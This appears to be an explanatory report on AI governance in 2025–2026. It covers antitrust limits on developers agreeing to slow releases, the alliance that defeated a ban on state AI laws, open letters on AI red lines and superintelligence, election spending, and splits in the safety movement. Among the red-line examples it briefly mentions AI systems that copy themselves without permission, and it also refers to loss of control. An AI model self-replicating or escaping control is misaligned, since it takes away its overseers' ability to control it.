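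The companies would reply that the delay makes everyone safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, and the society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The court held that the rule of reason covers an agreement's effects on competition, and that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Congress can change the law if it thinks competition is dangerous in some industry.

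Many real proposals would fall between these two cases. For example, developers might agree not to release a model until it has passed a test for one specific danger. Such an agreement resembles an ordinary product standard if the test is relevant and developers outside the agreement can take it on equal terms. It is harder to defend if the pass mark mainly serves to delay everyone's releases, or if its founders set one that only they can reach.

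There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to develop a technology slowly, because they can hurt the public as well as protect it. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that would have reduced pollution. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

Companies that are unsure whether a proposed plan would break antitrust law can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter before they act. In the letter, the department's antitrust division says whether it currently intends to sue. This gives the companies some reassurance but no immunity, because the department can change its mind and private parties or state governments can still sue. The Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, issues similar advisory opinions.

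The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats, if they did it properly. Much of the information that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange is similar. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less official advice about more ambitious collaboration.

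### What antitrust experts recommend

In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes the experts anonymously and does not count how many held each view, so it shows the range of their opinions better than how common each one was.

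Most of those quoted opposed a special exemption. One thought regulation in advance would be better, because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to protect the public. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help, perhaps in prompt business review letters. One supporter of this view warned that industries have a long history of passing off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

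One expert objected to the idea that an agency could excuse a loss of competition on safety grounds. They thought the Professional Engineers case might rule that out, and that companies would soon ask for exceptions to serve other social goals. They preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. At least one person thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance.

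OpenAI says it needs no antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That is plausible for common tests, incident reports and auditors' qualifications, which the Standards Authority would reportedly handle. It is much less plausible for the limits on speed that Amodei wants, which is presumably one reason he asked governments to help. A bill by the senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, but it would not settle whether they need a waiver to agree to slow down.

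The failure of the federal plan may have made the legal problem worse. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to fixed commissions on the exchange, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. Developers that set limits without such a supervisor could not use this argument. Antitrust law generally does still allow them to lobby together for a law that slows everyone down.

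### A safety standard or a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs rules, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Some people in the industry told The Information that the new authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

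Safety rules can shut out competitors even if nobody intends it. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $20 million for each new model. That is 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Exempting less capable models would protect most small companies, but not one that builds a very capable model, which is the competitor the founders have most reason to fear.

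Companies have also misused standards deliberately. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to what they had done. The case is a reason to ask who can vote in the new authority. FINRA gives people from outside the industry more board seats than people from inside it, and the AI companies could do the same.

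Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Slowing the race would benefit whichever company is ahead. Amodei could still be sincere, and a rule that helps the company proposing it may also be a good rule. But because the leading company would benefit, someone else should set the pace.

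A voluntary body could also make legislation seem less urgent. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating new organisations, without solving the problem. A draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic gives critics another reason for concern. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was not sure it was better than passing nothing (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

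The companies reply that they asked for federal oversight first and that waiting for it would leave the public with less protection. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company would back bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through", and cited airlines as an example of rivals that help one another with safety. Altman also welcomed a federal framework. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

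The companies did seek a government role, and the White House told them to go first, so the charge that they want to avoid all regulation is too simple. The charge that they want to shape the rules in their own favour is harder to dismiss, and it would apply even if every safety concern they raise is real. Airlines are also a weaker precedent than Lehane suggests, because their joint safety team includes the regulator and the pilots' unions. The AI version that Higgins proposed would also include regulators.

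The companies could answer much of the criticism by publishing the threshold for testing and the reasons for it, letting excluded developers appeal to someone independent, and giving the authority power to hold back a founder's own model. The last measure would burden the companies most and might need antitrust clearance, but it would also be the hardest to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out.

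## How do AI campaign groups with different aims work together?

AI campaign groups mostly cooperate by making the same demand at the same time, often for different reasons. They can't inspect one another, as nuclear operators do, or fine an ally that lets them down. Perhaps their clearest success came in 2025, when they stopped the US Congress from overriding state AI laws.

### The alliance against a ban on state AI laws

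In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lawyers call this federal pre-emption. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, championed the ban in the Senate. Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group that welcomed the ban's defeat. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* also lists 17 Republican governors among the opponents.

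| Opponents | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | To keep state laws that protect children online |
| State lawmakers and attorneys general | To keep protections against known harms, from deepfake scams to algorithmic discrimination |
| Unions and populist conservatives | To protect jobs and restrain technology companies |
| Defenders of states' rights, such as Senator Rand Paul | To let states experiment with their own rules |
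| AI safety groups | To keep state safeguards while Congress had passed none |

The campaign groups shared one demand, which Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes as no blanket ban on state rules without a strong federal alternative. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the populist Steve Bannon could both support this demand because nobody had to say what the alternative should contain.

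Cruz came close to splitting the opposition. Reason reported that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on recording artists and child sexual abuse material. Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws, but critics said the new text would still block any law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* quotes the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell calling the new text "another giveaway to tech companies". The deal collapsed, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban.

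The Senate removed the ban on state AI regulation on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates senators' agreement, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had failed. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* notes that Cruz blamed China, California's Democratic governor and "radical left-wing groups", among others, but not the many Republican officials who had opposed the ban. Their involvement made it hard to dismiss the campaign as a left-wing cause.

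An exemption that reliably protected children might have broken up the alliance. It would have given Blackburn and the child-safety groups much of what they wanted, leaving AI safety groups with fewer allies.

### What became of the alliance

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws later in 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, but Congress left the measure out in December. MacKenzie's *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA* lists parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers and state lawmakers among the objectors. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group that took part in the campaign against it.

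On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order exempts child-safety laws (State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation*), so some members of the alliance had less reason to fight it. Lobbying senators can't stop a lawsuit, so groups with legal expertise became more important. One of them, the privacy group EPIC, has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

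A draft bill in June 2026 tested the alliance differently, by offering some members something they wanted. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed to freeze state laws on AI development for three years, but also to require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

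A bill with stricter audits might still divide the alliance, because inspecting the largest developers does little for members worried about biased hiring software. By late November Congress was considering a federal floor, a national minimum that states could exceed, while the trade group CCIA argued for a single rulebook (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The alliance could support a floor more easily than a single rulebook, since no member would have to give up a state law.

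### Two public statements

Two open letters in autumn 2025 tried to show that people with different worries wanted international or national limits on AI.

| | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | *Statement on Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 22 September 2025 | 22 October 2025 |
| Organisers | The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society | The Future of Life Institute |
| Demand | Governments should agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it |
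| Signatures | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition |
| Frontier developers | Senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed | No head of an American frontier developer signed |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. So did PauseAI, which wants such companies to stop, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. They could all sign partly because the campaign endorses no particular red line, which let them agree on the principle and leave the hard cases for later. The campaign only gives examples, which range from social scoring and sexual images of children to AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

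The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is more specific, since it names something several companies say they are trying to build. Its signers included Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, offered the statement to the heads of all the American frontier developers, and none signed. Three leading executives, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but it asked only that the risk be made a global priority.

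An OpenAI employee who didn't sign the statement argued that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how to separate work on it from other AI research, and that a ban might push companies and countries to develop it in secret. Another critic would have signed if the statement had asked only for safety, but objected to requiring public support, because people had also opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. Fear probably stopped some other people from signing. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company wanted to sign but worried about their career, though the OpenAI employee didn't expect signers at OpenAI to suffer for it.

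Signers didn't all read the superintelligence statement the same way. One of them, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark defends its vague terms, arguing that lawyers and experts can settle definitions once there is political will for a law. That is reasonable for a petition, but supporters may find that they want different laws when the definitions have to be settled.

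Neither campaign had reached its goal by early December 2026. The red lines organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months and reported that the same six kinds of danger came up each time, including biological weapons, loss of control and harm to children. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). But in late November the UN secretary-general was still asking governments to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)), so the red lines campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

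The superintelligence statement has had no binding effect either. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon join forces against superintelligence development* notes that developers had already ignored a 2023 letter in which the same institute asked for a six-month pause. The idea of a ban has nevertheless entered electoral politics. In October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, called for one. The statement may have made that easier, but so did a year of incidents involving AI agents.

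### Pro-safety money in the 2026 elections

Several political committees spent money in the 2026 elections to support AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin describe three of them in an article from mid-October:

- **Guardrails Alliance** had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future, the fund that opposes most AI regulation.
- **Tomorrow Together**, which attacked Republicans over AI in close races, announced $4 million in spending.
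- **Public First**, which has Anthropic's backing, gave a further $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety legislation.

Hashim and Irwin treat the groups as one coalition and mention no race in which the groups supported rival candidates. But the groups' approaches differed. A committee that attacks Republicans could make it harder to keep the support of the conservatives who helped defeat pre-emption. Campaigners who want Anthropic to stop building more powerful models have reason to be wary of Public First, even when they like its candidate.

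The article's figures don't show that the safety coalition had outspent Leading the Future, although the article presents it as willing to do so. The three sums add up to $8.2 million, and the coalition's total was higher because Public First had also made earlier gifts. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million in all, including $8.2 million opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores.

The donors got less for that money than they had hoped. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation after objections from OpenAI employees, who were among the fund's most effective opponents.

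### Work with developers or oppose them?

People who agree that AI could kill everyone are divided over how to treat the companies building it. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) sorts them into two camps. Camp A thinks somebody will build superintelligence whatever happens, so a careful company or country should get there first. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. Tegmark says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

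Opponents of the developers can point to promises that didn't last. *Do not accept*, a 2026 campaign website, records that Anthropic promised to pause development it couldn't make safe, then dropped the promise, arguing that a pause made no sense if rivals kept going. If competition can undo the promises of a company that people in the field trusted, persuading companies to promise more may achieve little. Safety researchers who work for developers also make those companies look more responsible, which could weaken public demand for a law. One reply to Tegmark welcomed the superintelligence statement because it broke up an alliance between people with incompatible aims.

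The best argument for working with developers is that nobody may stop them, in which case somebody has to make their models safer, and that usually requires access to the models. One reply to Tegmark argued for seeking global coordination while also preparing for a rushed world, in which a fairly responsible developer would not improve safety by stopping alone. Another reply criticised Camp B for having no realistic political plan. A worldwide ban would be far broader than any existing treaty, and the critic thought campaigners should study limited agreements such as the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia.

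Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if the race continues and 10% if governments stop it, and there is a 20% chance that they will. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. If safety work inside the companies cut the risk of catastrophe in a continued race to 30%, it would be worth doing even if it made a stop impossible, because 30% is below 34%. But if it cut that risk only to 37%, it would do more harm than good if it also reduced the chance of a stop to below about 11%. The two camps therefore disagree partly about how well safety research works and partly about how much it helps the companies avoid a stop.

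Many people in the field don't fit either camp. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a response to Tegmark, argues that trying to stop the race and preparing for it to continue are complementary. It also claims that preparation gets much more money, so even people who have more faith in the second plan might do more good by supporting the first. A sceptic replied that the plans conflict in practice, because someone who expects safety research to succeed has less reason to slow down.

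Several readers thought Tegmark's question would make the division worse. They pointed to climate change, which many Americans came to see as a test of party loyalty. One reader wrote that advocates of caution have strong arguments but are a minority, so they should prefer a discussion to a fight. Others answered that hiding a real disagreement doesn't resolve it, and that climate policy has advanced in many countries despite the dispute in the US.

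Campaigners who oppose the AI race also have differences, but they have found these easier to set aside. ControlAI, PauseAI and Stop AI all want a moratorium. They disagree about what should follow it, but they can postpone that disagreement because each needs the moratorium first. One participant in the discussion said that PauseAI currently saw itself and Stop AI as being on the same team.

### One movement or several?

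Ngo (2024), then at OpenAI, argues in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community creates some of its own opponents. Ngo calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to increase its own power whether or not its members want power for themselves. For example, it raises large sums, places people in government and influences who can use AI models. Outsiders resist because they can't easily check its motives. Ngo's examples include criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for faster, open development.

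Ngo recommends work that outsiders can see as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much control over AI. In Ngo's view, safety advocates should also care more about whether officials are competent than whether those officials already share the field's fears, because competent people will become worried as the evidence grows. Above all, Ngo wants advocates to stop thinking that they must ensure a good outcome by themselves, because this belief tempts them to control other people.

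A reviewer later gave the essay a score of zero. They thought that almost any issue becomes partisan in American politics once it is prominent enough, so a more cooperative manner would make little difference. Campaigners need public attention to pass laws, so on this view they have to accept some polarisation. The fight over pre-emption is a partial counterexample, because pre-emption became a prominent issue and people in both parties still opposed it.

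Other critics objected to treating the field as a single community. One, who ran an organisation in the field, said that some groups concerned about AI safety were trying to put others out of action. This critic had urged people to reconsider their ties with effective altruism and thought most of that movement's AI work did harm. Ngo compared such disputes to those between Episcopalians and Baptists, which matter greatly to members but look small to outsiders who see both as Christians. Ngo suggested judging whether groups form a single community by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share, and noted that people sensibly talk about "big tech" even though its companies compete.

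Both descriptions can be useful. A senator deciding how to vote on a bill may reasonably treat the groups as one lobby if they all oppose it. But a funder could be badly wrong to assume that they will share information or support one another's projects.

Leicht proposes that groups specialise and disagree in public, which would make it easier for outsiders to tell them apart. After disruptive climate protests by Extinction Rebellion, for example, groups with their own well-defined focus suffered less of the backlash. Leicht also wants to keep scientific experts separate from advocates, because opponents otherwise use the advocates' most contentious demands to discredit the science.

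The alliance against pre-emption worked much as Leicht recommends. Its members kept their own organisations and priorities but supported one demand. However, groups must actually be separate for opponents to believe they are. Humans First, a conservative group that began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety, can reach people its parent can't, but its origins make it easy for critics to link the two.

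### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some ethics researchers object to joint campaigns because they expect dramatic warnings about extinction to draw attention away from people AI already harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

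A much smaller survey, of 82 people, had similar results. Those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about bias (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). Asking people about safety first did not lower their concern about bias. It slightly raised their support for policies against bias, but with so few participants, the increase could easily be due to chance.

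These surveys measure what the public worries about, so competition for money or legislators' time could still be a problem. Some evidence from Europe suggests otherwise. Members of the European Parliament answered the 2023 letter calling for a pause with their own letter. They doubted its warnings about extinction but wanted action on AI, and their response may have helped speed up the AI Act.

Some policies, however, address one concern while making the other worse. People worried about extinction have sometimes preferred having only a few developers, because a race among many would be harder to slow. That would also give those few companies more power over workers and customers, which is one of the present harms other campaigners are trying to reduce.
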